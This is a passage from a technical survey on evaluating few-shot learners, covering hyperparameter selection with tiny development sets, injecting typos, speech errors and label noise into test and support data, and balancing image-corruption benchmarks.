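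With a pool of 32 labels, the order of the test scores changed, with cross-validation averaging 74.61 and Multi-Splits 73.62. Multi-Splits still had the higher correlation, 0.57 to 0.31. Only the correlation result supports Zheng and colleagues' claim that the size of the pool does not affect their conclusions. When Multi-Splits has just 16 labels to train on, the labels it holds out may be more useful for training.

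Selecting settings on a small development set can also favor ones that do little for test performance. Zheng and colleagues varied one setting at a time. When they changed how often PET was evaluated on the development set during training, the standard deviation on RTE was 3.0 points for the development score but only 0.5 for the test score. Frequent checks give the researcher more chances to stop when the model happens to do well on the development examples, and most of that gain does not carry over to the test set. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect on the RTE test score, with a standard deviation of 10 points, which makes the prompt the best choice for a researcher who can search over only one setting.

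Zheng and colleagues then re-evaluated published methods with Multi-Splits. With ALBERT, PET scored 81.75 on COPA, compared with 95.00 in the original paper. P-tuning, which learns its prompt as a list of numbers, scored 63.27 on RTE instead of 76.50. In the earlier papers, ADAPET beat P-tuning on COPA and lost to it on WiC, a task about word meanings. The new evaluation reversed both results. These reversals are uncertain too. On COPA, the two methods differ by 3.5 points, with standard deviations of 3.3 and 4.0 over the four runs.

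The comparison between ADAPET and PET shows why the selection procedure matters. ADAPET led by 3.7 points on average with ALBERT but by almost nothing with the larger DeBERTa. On two tasks, Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods across the whole range of settings. PET sometimes did extremely badly, while ADAPET stayed fairly stable but was less likely to reach a very high score. A researcher with 32 labels might well prefer ADAPET, but one with a large development set can avoid PET's bad settings and may see no reason to.

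As with FewGLUE, the standard deviations in *FewNLU* do not include the variation from drawing different examples, because Multi-Splits reshuffles a single pool.

### Estimating accuracy and ranking models

A researcher with a single task may also want to know how accurate the chosen model will be. A clinic with 25 labelled scans learns little about this from a benchmark average over hundreds of other tasks. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023) studied how well accuracy on a single task can be estimated from the support set alone. They tested five learners on three image collections, using tasks with five classes and five examples per class. For each task, they compared the estimate with the model's accuracy on a large query set, which they treated as the true value.

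They tried setting aside one part of the support set, five-fold cross-validation, *leave-one-out* cross-validation (where each fold is a single example) and *bootstrapping*, which draws training examples with replacement and tests on the rest. A draw of 25 contains about 16 different examples on average, so the model trains on much less data than the final one will, and the test usually underestimates the final model's performance.

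Five-fold cross-validation gave the best estimates of a model's accuracy. On miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs, prototypical networks were 66.1% accurate. The average estimate was 64.0% with five-fold cross-validation, 51.7% with leave-one-out cross-validation and 37.7% with bootstrapping.

On individual tasks, though, the five-fold estimate was wrong by an average of nine points. Dividing the examples better would probably not help much, because each of the 25 examples is already tested once. Even if the 25 predictions were independent, chance alone would produce an average error of about 7.6 points at this accuracy. On miniImageNet, every combination of learner and estimator had at least a 50% chance of being wrong by more than ten points.

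Leave-one-out did badly because it unbalances the classes. Holding out one of a class's five examples leaves four in the support set, while the other classes still have five. The test example always comes from that smaller class, which the model is therefore less likely to predict. For MAML, a learner that starts from weights trained to adapt quickly, the leave-one-out estimate on the CIFAR-FS image collection was 16.8%, worse than guessing among five classes, when the true accuracy was 69.5%. Shimabucoro and colleagues checked this explanation by increasing the number of classes while keeping the support set the same size, which leaves fewer examples in each class, and the error grew as they expected.

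An estimate that is far too low can still be useful for choosing a model if it is too low by about the same amount for every candidate. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that bootstrapping and leave-one-out ranked the learners better than five-fold cross-validation, but no method ranked them well. The highest average correlation with the true ranking was about 0.4.

They also used each method to pick one of the five learners for each task. On CIFAR-FS, the learners picked by bootstrapping averaged 73.4%, compared with 73.3% for leave-one-out and 72.4% for five-fold cross-validation. The confidence intervals overlap, and the differences on the other two collections were even smaller. Picking the best learner for each task with the query set gave 80.1%, but that figure includes some luck because the learners were picked and scored on the same query set.

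On miniImageNet, using prototypical networks for every task gave 66.1%, while the best method for selecting a model for each task reached 64.3%. A researcher would need results from other tasks to know that prototypical networks were the safe choice, but those results are often easier to get than more labels for the task at hand.

Selection worked better when the candidates were versions of one simple learner. Shimabucoro and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalize large weights in a logistic regression classifier. This raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1% on miniImageNet and from 71.2% to 72.9% on CIFAR-FS. On Meta-Album, which combines images from many fields, accuracy fell by about one point, well within the uncertainty.

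The finding in favour of leave-one-out does not seem to carry over to fine-tuned language models. Zheng and colleagues found that its correlation with test scores was 0.20 on WiC, −0.51 on RTE and −0.80 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They attribute this to having only one development example per run, which makes the selection close to random. But random selection would give a correlation near zero, and a value of −0.80 means that the settings leave-one-out scored highest were mostly among the worst. Holding out one example unbalances the classes, which pushes the correlation below zero, but the imbalance is slight when 63 examples remain. Shimabucoro and colleagues also ranked separate learners, while Zheng and colleagues ranked settings of a single learner.

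### Averaging over settings instead of choosing

Luo and colleagues avoid model selection in FewTrans because they doubt it can be reliable with so few labels. They fine-tuned DINOv2-small on ten 1-shot tasks from EuroSAT, all with the same classes, and found the best settings for each task. The best number of passes through the training data (*epochs*) ranged from 15 to 40. The best learning rate varied by a factor of 25 for the pretrained network and by a factor of 20 for the new classification layer.

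Luo and colleagues also measured how much a poor choice of settings lowers accuracy, since different optima would matter little if nearby settings worked equally well. On a single EuroSAT task, accuracy ranged from about 20% to more than 60% over the settings they tried. When the learning rates were too high, accuracy varied irregularly and often fell to half its best value or less.

Settings from one dataset may not suit another. The best average number of epochs was 10 for UCF101, a collection of images of human actions, and 50 for images of plant diseases. Cross-validation cannot work with one example per class, because holding out that example leaves nothing to train on. With slightly more examples, it changes the task, because five-fold cross-validation on a 5-shot task tests how well settings work with four examples per class.

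Luo and colleagues instead train the learner once with every combination of settings in a grid and average the results, which they call a *hyperparameter ensemble*. (Hyperparameters are the settings that a researcher chooses before training.) For each test image *x*, every adapted model produces a *logit*, or raw score, for each class. If $g_{\phi_i}(x)$ is the list of logits from the model with the *i*th combination, the ensemble's scores are

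$$S(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_{\phi_i}(x)$$

and the image gets the label with the highest average score. The middle of the grid comes from the best settings on a separate dataset. For each learning rate, the grid also includes values five times higher and five times lower. With three training lengths as well, a vision model that has two learning rates needs 27 training runs per task.

Luo and colleagues compared the ensemble with its individual members on 50 one-shot tasks from EuroSAT and 50 from Aircraft, a set of images of aircraft models. The figures below use a grid of nine learning-rate combinations.

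| Accuracy (%) | EuroSAT | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single combination | 42.48 | 60.45 |
| Average of the nine | 59.98 | 61.40 |
| Best single combination | 71.01 | 61.92 |
| Ensemble of the nine | 70.21 | 63.39 |

On EuroSAT, the ensemble came within a point of the best combination, even though three of its nine members were less than 50% accurate. A combination picked at random would have scored ten points lower on average.

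On Aircraft, the ensemble was 1.5 points more accurate than any of its members, so its score includes a gain from combining models that no single fine-tuned model would have. This is a drawback when comparing learners, because the gain can differ between them. If two methods are equally accurate but one's mistakes vary more across settings, averaging will cancel more of its errors and give it a higher score.

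Luo and colleagues see the ensemble as a fair test because a method that is sensitive to its settings has more bad members, which lower its score. They found a correlation of 0.38 between a method's sensitivity and the gap between its best single score and its ensemble score. The positive correlation supports their argument, but sensitivity accounts for only about 14% of the variation in that gap. The ensemble score therefore combines the effects of the method, its sensitivity and the benefit of averaging. It is a reasonable measure for someone who will use the ensemble, but it can mislead someone who plans to deploy one model.

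The ensemble also needs labels from a separate dataset, which the researcher uses to find the middle of the grid. The exact spacing seems to matter little, since average accuracy stayed about the same when Luo and colleagues spaced the learning rates by factors of three, five or ten.

Some of the improvements that specialised methods for adapting CLIP had shown in their original papers disappeared under this protocol. Luo and colleagues adapted CLIP with six such methods and tested it on images from classes it had not been adapted to. CLIP scored 69.3% on these classes without any adaptation. All six methods lowered the score, to between 64.4% and 68.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model raised it to 71.3%. FewTrans also uses different datasets and tasks from those papers, so its handling of settings may explain only part of the change.

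### Settings chosen on clean data

These four studies measured how selection affects ordinary accuracy, and Luo and colleagues leave tests on shifted and adversarial data to future work. In a robustness evaluation, researchers usually have to choose settings before seeing any results on noisy data, and the settings that work best on clean data may not work best on noisy data.

In the sentiment task, suppose long training gives 90% accuracy on clean reviews and 76% on reviews with typos, while short training gives 88% and 82% (these figures are also invented). On a development set of ten clean sentences, long training gets nine right and short training gets eight, so the researcher chooses long training and reports a drop of 14 points. If two of the ten sentences had been different, short training might have scored higher, and the reported drop would have been six points. A learner can therefore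 look fragile because its settings were selected only for accuracy on clean text.

Choosing settings on the test set adds another error. The settings with the highest clean test score are likely to be partly lucky on those particular reviews. The noisy copies come from the same reviews, so they share some of the luck, but usually not all of it. If chance errors in the clean and noisy scores have the same spread and a correlation of $\rho$, the reported drop is too large on average by

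$$(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[e_{h^*}]$$

where $e_{h^*}$ is the chance error in the clean score of the chosen settings. Suppose 16 combinations are equally good and their scores have independent chance errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest clean score will then be about 2.6 points too high on average. With a correlation of 0.6, the researcher will overstate the drop by about one point, even though none of the 16 is really less robust than the others.

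A researcher can also choose settings on noisy data without collecting more labels, because swapping letters in the ten development sentences leaves their labels unchanged. Using several noisy copies of each sentence makes the result depend less on one set of typos. The copies still come from only ten sentences, so they do little to compensate for an unrepresentative sample of reviews.

If the development and test typos follow the same rule, the score measures robustness to an error the researcher prepared for. Using letter swaps in development and keyboard mistakes in the test would show whether the chosen settings also help with errors the researcher did not anticipate. Either approach changes how the researcher chooses settings, and therefore the learner being tested, so two learners are comparable only if the researcher chooses settings the same way for both.

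With the hyperparameter ensemble, researchers don't have to choose between clean and noisy development data for each task, but they still need one or the other to find the middle of the ensemble's grid. The ensemble could also reduce the robustness drop directly if typos lead its members to make different mistakes, so robustness tests that use it should report each member's drop as well as the ensemble's.

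## Adding natural and synthetic noise to test inputs

After choosing the learner's settings, the researcher needs a noisy copy of the test set. The noise rate means something different for each method of adding errors, so two researchers can both report "40% noise" after damaging very different amounts of text.

### Collecting real misspellings

Natural noise usually starts with text that somebody has corrected. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, tested translation into English from German, French and Czech. Their misspellings came from Wikipedia edit histories for German and French, and from corrected essays for Czech. The method works like this:

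1. Find corrections of single words and record each pair, such as "definately" and "definitely".
2. Build a table that lists the known misspellings of each word.
3. Go through the test text and replace each word that has an entry in the table, with a chosen probability.
4. If a word has several known misspellings, pick one at random.

A table of human errors shows which errors people make but not how often they make them, so noise drawn from it includes rare errors as often as common ones. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) also estimated the frequencies. Their program, KaziText, uses collections of corrected writing to measure how often people make eight kinds of error, including missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings and words in the wrong order. The share of words and punctuation marks with errors ranged from 4.7%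 in essays by native English-speaking students to 22.1% in essays by people learning Czech. KaziText also draws a separate error rate for each sentence, because real errors tend to cluster in some sentences.

A researcher can also start with noisy text and have people correct it, as Náplava and colleagues did with 2,223 Czech sentences typed by users of a translation website. A model trained on clean text scored 50.9 BLEU on the corrected sentences and 43.3 on the originals. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. These errors are natural in the strict sense, but someone has to correct every sentence by hand.

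### Generating typos and speech errors

Synthetic noise can be generated without corrected text. A program that swaps letters must check that the word has changed, because swapping the two e's in "feel" has no effect and a one-letter word has nothing to swap. To imitate keyboard typos, a program replaces a letter with one from an adjacent key. The result may be a real word, such as "hood" for "good", which a spelling checker would miss.

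MulTypo, the typo generator introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, combines several such rules with findings about how people type:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
2. It picks a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length, because longer words attract more typos.
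3. It picks a letter, favouring later ones and never choosing the first.
4. It inserts a letter (15.25% of the time) or replaces, deletes or swaps letters (28.25% each). Replacements come from the keys immediately to the left and right, and swaps only involve letters that a touch typist would type with different hands.
5. It halves that word's chance of selection and repeats the process until it has added enough typos.

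MulTypo skips digits and number words, since changing "three" could change the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Human judges rated an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's errors as natural, compared with 4.8 for a simpler generator that ignored the keyboard. MulTypo did significantly better in all 12 languages except Arabic.

Speech-recognition errors are harder to write as rules, because they depend on what words sound like. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, trained a model to imitate them. They ran a small speech recogniser, Whisper-Tiny, on more than 1,000 hours of recordings with known transcripts. This gave them pairs of correct and mistaken text, which they sorted by *word error rate*:

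$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{\text{substituted} + \text{deleted} + \text{inserted words}}{\text{words in the correct transcript}}$$

A 20-word sentence with one substitution, one deletion and one insertion has a word error rate of 15%. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs into four groups by word error rate, from below 10% to between 30% and 40%, and fine-tuned a small language model on 80,000 pairs from each group. The four models could then add speech errors to text that nobody had spoken, in this case 1,000 questions from MMLU.

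The language models that Wang and colleagues tested, including ChatGPT-3.5, lost accuracy as the error rate rose. Errors typical of scanned text, such as confusing letters that look alike, reduced accuracy more than speech recognition errors at similar rates. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a speech recogniser usually outputs real words, while a scanning error breaks a word into fragments that are rare in the model's training data. But replacing one real word with another can make a review's label wrong. If the recogniser turns "I can't recommend it" into "I can recommend it", a learner that reads the new sentence correctly is marked wrong.

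### Why equal rates can mean unequal doses

Suppose a review has 20 words, and the misspelling table has entries for eight of them. At a rate of 100%, a letter-swapping rule alters all 20 words, assuming each has letters that can be swapped, while the table alters only eight. MulTypo adds 20 typos, but some fall on the same word, so it alters about 15 words if all the words in the review are the same length.

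| Nominal rate | Words altered by a rule that changes each chosen word once | Average words altered using the table | Approximate average words altered by MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 40% | 8 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 70% | 14 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 100% | 20 | 8 | 15 |

Rounding can also change how much noise is added. At a rate of 10%, MulTypo adds no typos to a review of four words or fewer, so a test set with many such reviews will have fewer typos than expected at that rate.

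In the translation study by Karpukhin and colleagues, the actual noise rate was far below the nominal rate. Even at the maximum nominal rate, their tables altered only about 20% to 50% of tokens (roughly, words), depending on the language.

| Source language | Tokens altered at the maximum rate | BLEU, clean | BLEU, noisy | Share of clean score lost | Loss per 1% of tokens altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
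| German | 39.4% | 34.2 | 12.5 | 63% | 1.6% |
| French | 53.7% | 39.6 | 11.5 | 71% | 1.3% |
| Czech | 24.5% | 27.5 | 16.6 | 39% | 1.6% |

Dividing the loss by the share of altered tokens gives the same result for translation from Czech and from German, although Czech looks much more robust when we compare scores at the same nominal rate. The two are also equal at a nominal rate of 25%, with a loss of about 1.9% for each 1% of tokens altered. This correction is rough because the damage may not grow linearly, though Náplava and colleagues found a roughly linear decline up to 30% of tokens, the highest level they tested.

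If a table covers a share *c* of the words and the researcher wants to alter a share *d*, the nominal rate should be

$$r = \frac{d}{c}$$

If the table covers eight of 20 words, altering a quarter of the 20 requires changing 62.5% of the covered words, and changing all of them alters only 40% of the text. To compare natural and synthetic noise while keeping the number and position of altered words the same, a researcher can use the table to alter one copy of the text, then swap letters in the same words of a second copy.

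Without this kind of matching, it is hard to tell why one type of noise does more damage than another. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) added errors to Wikipedia passages and asked fine-tuned models questions about them. RoBERTa answered 85.8% of questions correctly on clean passages, 54.9% with natural misspellings, 46.1% with letter swaps and 30.4% with keyboard typos. Aspillaga and colleagues suggest that natural misspellings were easier because the model had seen similar ones in pretraining. That may be true, but they could add natural misspellings only to words with a recorded error, while the synthetic rules applied to every word. Having fewer altered words could explain some or all of the advantage.

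Náplava and colleagues set the amount of noise by scaling every error rate until KaziText altered the intended share of tokens. They found that the amount of noise mattered far more than the mix of errors. For example, the errors of native speakers and language learners had similar effects on Czech translation at the same noise level. Tasks that depend on a particular feature of the text were exceptions. Converting everything to lower case reduced the scores of models that find names in English and Czech text by more than 30 points, but reduced the German model's score by only nine. German capitalises all nouns, so a capital letter is weaker evidence that a word is a name.

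Researchers also have to decide which error rates are realistic. A rate of 40% or 70% is far above anything in the collections that Náplava and colleagues used, even though their counts include grammar and punctuation errors. Judges also rated MulTypo's sentences as less natural at higher rates. High rates can still show where a learner breaks down, but the performance drop at 5% or 10% is more relevant to most users.

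### What typos do to current open models

The MulTypo study tested 18 open language models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were trained to follow instructions. The study used six datasets in up to 12 languages, covering logical inference, multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems and translation. By default, each prompt contained three demonstrations in total. MulTypo added typos only to the test items, at nominal rates of 10%, 40% and 70%.

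Typos reduced accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. At the 10% typo rate, Qwen's accuracy barely changed on inference but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test. On mathematics problems, it fell from about 40% without typos to 27% at the 70% rate. The instruction-tuned Gemma models' accuracy on the same problems fell from about 48% to 33% at the 40% rate. Instruction tuning generally raised accuracy on clean text without making the models less sensitive to typos.

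The MulTypo study concludes that larger models are somewhat more robust. At the 10% rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score and the largest lost 3.7%, but their losses in percentage points were almost identical, at about 2.4 and 2.3. The largest model lost a smaller share because it started from a much higher score. Qwen's relative losses showed no clear trend with size (5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%).

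The researchers also compared MulTypo with random-letter errors and with real edits from Wikipedia, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. At a nominal rate of 70%, the model solved 38.8% of mathematics problems with MulTypo errors, 16.4% with Wikipedia edits and 12.0% with random letters. The paper describes MulTypo's effect as generally between the other two, but MulTypo had the smallest effect in 12 of its 15 comparisons.

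The paper's explanation is that models have already seen realistic typos during training. Another possible explanation is the amount of noise. MulTypo spares numbers, leaves first letters intact and sometimes puts two typos in one word. If the other methods do not do the same, they damage more of the information needed to solve a mathematics problem. Some of the Wikipedia edits also replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which is not a typo.

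### Whether more examples help

MulTypo compared prompts with zero, one, three and five demonstrations to see whether more demonstrations make a model more robust. Accuracy rose for Gemma and Qwen up to three demonstrations, but the gap between clean and noisy accuracy stayed nearly the same. More demonstrations did not help OLMo and sometimes lowered its accuracy.

An older experiment seems to contradict this. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, turns questions into database queries. They altered the questions in seven ways, including typos, deleted words, synonyms and complete paraphrases. For each alteration, a program generated 20 versions of a question and kept the ten closest in meaning, and a human expert chose the best.

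Zhuo and colleagues measured *robust accuracy*, the share of a model's initially correct answers that stay correct after the questions are altered. In the original sentiment example, the learner labelled 180 clean reviews correctly and got 30 of them wrong after typos were added, so its robust accuracy would be 150/180, or 83%. The table gives the results for GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, with the robustness drop added for comparison.

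| Clean examples in the prompt | Accuracy, original questions | Average accuracy, altered questions | Drop in points | Drop from typos alone | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.5% | 53.4% | 13.1 | 3.3 | 75.7% |
| 10 | 74.4% | 56.8% | 17.6 | 2.4 | 77.3% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 60.4% | 19.2 | 1.7 | 78.7% |
| 50 | 84.6% | 66.6% | 18.0 | 2.2 | 83.2% |

With more examples, Codex became more robust when measured by robust accuracy, but less robust when measured by how many points its accuracy dropped. Both can happen because a model that answers more of the original questions correctly has more correct answers that can become wrong when the questions are altered.

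However, the published figures for the 50-example prompt are inconsistent. A robust accuracy of 83.2% would mean that Codex answered 70.4% of all questions correctly both before and after the alteration, yet it answered only 66.6% of the altered questions correctly. The other two figures in that row allow a robust accuracy of at most 78.7%, which would be a gain of three points over the five-example prompt instead of nearly eight. The results on Scholar, a set of questions about academic papers, do not have this problem. Robust accuracy on Scholar rose from 51.1% with three examples to 56.0% with ten.

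Neither study gives much reason to expect that adding clean examples will shrink the drop in accuracy from typos, although extra examples usually raise accuracy on both clean and noisy text. On GeoQuery, the drop stayed within a few points and showed no steady trend as examples were added. On Scholar, it grew from about four points with three examples to six with ten.

The choice of prompt examples made a larger difference. Zhuo and colleagues grouped GeoQuery's training questions by wording and took one from each of 50 groups. With these varied examples, accuracy fell by 7.9 points on altered questions. With the 50 questions that were most predictable according to GPT-2, an older language model, it fell by 25.1 points. Each method was tested with only one set of examples, but the results show that the support set can change the drop in accuracy on altered questions as well as ordinary accuracy.

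### Where to put the noise

A prompt for in-context learning has three parts that could contain errors: the instructions, the demonstrations and the query. Where to add noise depends on what the researcher wants to know. A developer usually writes the instructions once and can proofread them, while users keep typing new queries, so adding errors only to the query is a realistic test of a finished product. If the demonstrations are unedited reviews, they should contain errors too.

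Applying the same noise rate to the demonstrations and the query can also produce different numbers of typos. If a prompt has ten demonstrations and a query, each 20 words long, a 10% rate puts 20 typos in the demonstrations and two in the query. Noisy demonstrations could therefore have a larger effect simply because they contain more typos.

For a learner that compares queries with class averages, we can work out part of the effect. Suppose typos move the query's vector by $\delta$ and the prototype of class *k* by $\bar\delta_k$, the average movement of its support examples. The distance between them becomes

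$$\big\|\,(f(x)+\delta) - (c_k+\bar\delta_k)\,\big\|$$

If typos shift all sentences in roughly the same direction, the query's shift $\delta$ and the prototype's shift $\bar\delta_k$ are similar and largely cancel. Corrupting both the support set and the query could then do less harm than corrupting only one of them. If typos shift each sentence in a different direction, the shifts partly average out in the prototype, but nothing offsets the query's shift.

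Experiments have only partly tested how the placement of noise affects accuracy. Aspillaga and colleagues tested models on pairs of sentences, where the model must decide whether the second sentence (the *hypothesis*) follows from the first (the *premise*). They added the meaningless phrase "and true is true". One copy in the hypothesis lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.0% to 64.3%, but five copies in the premise lowered it only to 87.5%. For XLNet, another model, adding more copies to the hypothesis restored accuracy almost to its original level. The effect therefore depended on both the position and the number of copies. A single typo in the hypothesis lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 4.7 points.

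The position of the noise can also affect performance. Wang and colleagues added an unrelated conversation before each MMLU question. ChatGPT-3.5's performance declined by 3.8% when the conversation appeared as earlier turns in the chat, and by 7.5% when it was in the same message as the question. Newer models also have trouble with irrelevant context. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an unrelated chat history to unchanged questions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score on 11 datasets from 77.8 to 62.5. These experiments tested distraction, and a model that ignores an irrelevant conversation may still misread misspelt words.

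Zhuo and colleagues come closest to testing noisy demonstrations. They took a prompt with ten clean GeoQuery examples and added an altered copy of each. Robust accuracy on altered questions was 77.3% before the change and between 77.3% and 78.5% after it, depending on the type of alteration. Adding ten new clean examples instead raised it to 78.7%. On Scholar, ordinary accuracy rose from 23.1% to about 35% with altered copies and to 40.3% with new clean examples. This suggests that labeling new examples helps more than adding noisy copies of existing ones, but it doesn't show what happens when all the demonstrations are noisy, because the clean originals stayed in the prompt.

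None of these studies adds the same errors to the query, demonstrations and instructions in turn. A researcher could do that with eight versions of each prompt, one for every combination of clean and noisy parts. The test should also include a version with the same number of errors in each part, to separate the effect of where the errors are from the effect of how many there are. Until someone runs such a test on few-shot learners, a performance drop measured with noisy queries should not be used to estimate the drop from noisy demonstrations.

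### Repeating the noise draw

One random draw of noise may damage the word "terrible" in a short review, while the next damages "the". When MulTypo added typos at the 10% rate, Gemma's average score in English rose from 56.4 to 57.5. Typos are unlikely to improve a model's understanding of English, so a more plausible explanation is that their real effect was small and chance changes in individual answers outweighed it.

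Náplava and colleagues repeated every experiment with five random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. In the sentiment task, five noisy copies of the same 200 reviews might give drops of 12, 9, 14, 11 and 10 points (again, invented figures). The average drop is 11.2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9, but a researcher who tested only the third copy would have reported 14.

For a paired comparison, the researcher should test both learners on the same five noisy copies of the test inputs and reuse those copies with each support set. If every support set gets its own noise draw, the researcher cannot tell how much of the spread in results comes from the noise and how much comes from the support set.

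Some forms of noise vary little between runs. If a misspelling table has one entry per word and the replacement rate is 100%, every run produces the same text. The standard deviation across runs is then zero for a learner that always gives the same answer to the same input, but the result still depends on which misspellings the table contains. Results from the Codex study similarly depend on which altered questions the human experts selected. To find out how much these choices matter, a researcher would need another table or another set of selected questions.

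### Balancing image corruptions

Image benchmarks often average a model's accuracy over synthetic corruptions such as blur, grain, rotation and changes in brightness. A suite with three kinds of grain and one change of colour therefore gives grain three times the weight of colour.

| Drop in points (invented figures) | Each of three kinds of grain | Colour change | Average of four corruptions | Average of two categories |
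|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 20 | 2 | 15.5 | 11 |
| Learner B | 10 | 16 | 11.5 | 13 |

Learner B looks more robust in the average of four corruptions, and learner A looks more robust when grain and colour count equally.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, studied whether this kind of balance makes a suite better at predicting robustness to natural changes in images. They first had to decide which corruptions belong together. Two corruptions *overlap* if training a model on one also makes it more robust to the other:

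$$O_{1,2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{s}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{s}} + \frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{s}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are models trained on corruptions 1 and 2 respectively, and *s* is a model trained only on clean images. *R* is a model's accuracy on a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. The first fraction compares the gain in robustness to corruption 2 from training on corruption 1 with the gain from training on corruption 2 itself. The second fraction does the same with the corruptions swapped.

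Laugros and colleagues calculated this score for every pair among 40 corruptions and used the scores to sort the corruptions into six categories. They then built thousands of synthetic suites and measured how much accuracy 21 image classifiers lost on each suite and on five sets of naturally different images, including sketches, artistic pictures and objects photographed from unusual angles. If a suite predicts natural robustness well, classifiers that lose a lot of accuracy on its corruptions should also lose a lot on the natural images.

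Balanced suites with two corruptions from each of six categories had an average correlation of 0.740 with the natural tests. Laugros and colleagues then replaced some corruptions so that some categories had more than others, keeping 12 in total and at least one from each category. The correlation fell to 0.680 in the most unbalanced suites. Covering more categories also helped. With six corruptions in total, the correlation was 0.668 for suites covering two categories and 0.716 for suites covering all six. Expanding the six-category suites to 18 corruptions raised it to 0.748.

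The effect of balance is fairly small and varies across natural tests. Moderate imbalance made almost no difference for ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set. Two established suites also correlated more strongly with robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.857 and 0.920) than the largest balanced suites did (0.785). How well a suite predicts robustness can therefore depend on the natural change being tested.

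All 21 classifiers had trained on far more images than a few-shot learner gets, so the correlations may be different for few-shot learners. Balancing the categories still requires no new tests, since a researcher can average the drops within each category before averaging across categories. The same method would keep typos from dominating the average on a text benchmark with four kinds of typo and one kind of speech error.

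## Wrong labels in the examples and the test set

Typos usually leave a review's label correct, but labels can be wrong too. Wrong labels in the support set can lower the learner's accuracy, while those in the test set can make the robustness drop look smaller or larger than it is.

### What a noise rate means with five examples

Researchers usually add wrong labels by rule. With *symmetric* noise, a mislabelled example is equally likely to get any of the other labels, so a cat may be labelled "truck" as easily as "dog". With *class-dependent* noise, some mix-ups are more common than others, as they are when people label data. *Paired* noise is an extreme version, in which all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

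The noise rate can also mean two things. Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, fix the number of wrong examples. At 40% noise, exactly two of the five images under each label belong to another class. Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) instead flip each label with a given probability in *NLPrompt*, a study of how to adapt CLIP when some labels are wrong. If a researcher flips each of five labels with a probability of 40%, the number of wrong ones varies:

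| Wrong labels among five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 8% | 26% | 35% | 23% | 8% | 1% |

If each of five labels independently has a 40% chance of being wrong, about a third of draws have exactly two wrong labels, and in 32% most of the labels are wrong. With 15 examples, most labels would be wrong in 21% of draws, and with 500 this would almost never happen. Two few-shot studies that both report 40% noise may therefore have run quite different tests.

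Flipping labels also changes class sizes. If one positive sentence in the sentiment task is relabeled "negative", the positive label has four sentences, all correct, and the negative label has six, one of them wrong. Liang and colleagues avoid this by swapping in images from other classes, so every label still has five.

### How wrong labels move a class average

A wrong label moves a prototype in the same way as any other replaced example. If *m* of the *n* examples under a label are wrong, the prototype becomes

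$$\tilde c = \Big(1-\frac{m}{n}\Big)\,c_{\text{correct}} + \frac{m}{n}\,c_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $c_{\text{correct}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the averages of the correct and wrong examples. One wrong label in five moves the prototype a fifth of the way from the average of the four correct examples to the wrong one.

Suppose all positive reviews sit at +1 on a line and all negative reviews at −1, so the boundary between the classes is at 0. If a negative review gets into the positive examples, the positive prototype moves from 1 to 0.6 and the boundary moves to −0.2. The learner then classifies a mildly negative review at −0.1 as positive. If a positive review also gets into the negative examples, the negative prototype moves to −0.6 and the boundary returns to 0. In this simplified case, equal numbers of errors in the two classes cancel out unless most of the labels are wrong, in which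 case every answer reverses. Real reviews are more scattered, so prototypes that have moved closer together give less reliable answers even when the errors are balanced.

With more classes, it also matters which classes the wrong examples come from. Suppose there are five classes whose centres are all equally far apart, and two of the five support examples for each class are wrong. An item's *margin* is how much closer it is to its own prototype than to the nearest other one, in squared distance. For a typical item, the margin falls to 40% of its original size if the two wrong examples come from different classes, and to 20% if they come from the same class, as in paired noise.

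### Replacing the mean

Liang and colleagues tested whether other kinds of average resist wrong labels better. They used tasks with five classes and five images per class, drawn from MiniImageNet and the larger TieredImageNet. They averaged accuracy over 10,000 test tasks. All but one of the learners used the same pretrained image network with its weights frozen, so the differences in accuracy come mostly from how each learner combines its examples.

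Their simplest alternative is the *spatial median*. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the examples, while the median minimises the total distance without squaring:

$$p = \arg\min_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|p - f(x_i)\|$$

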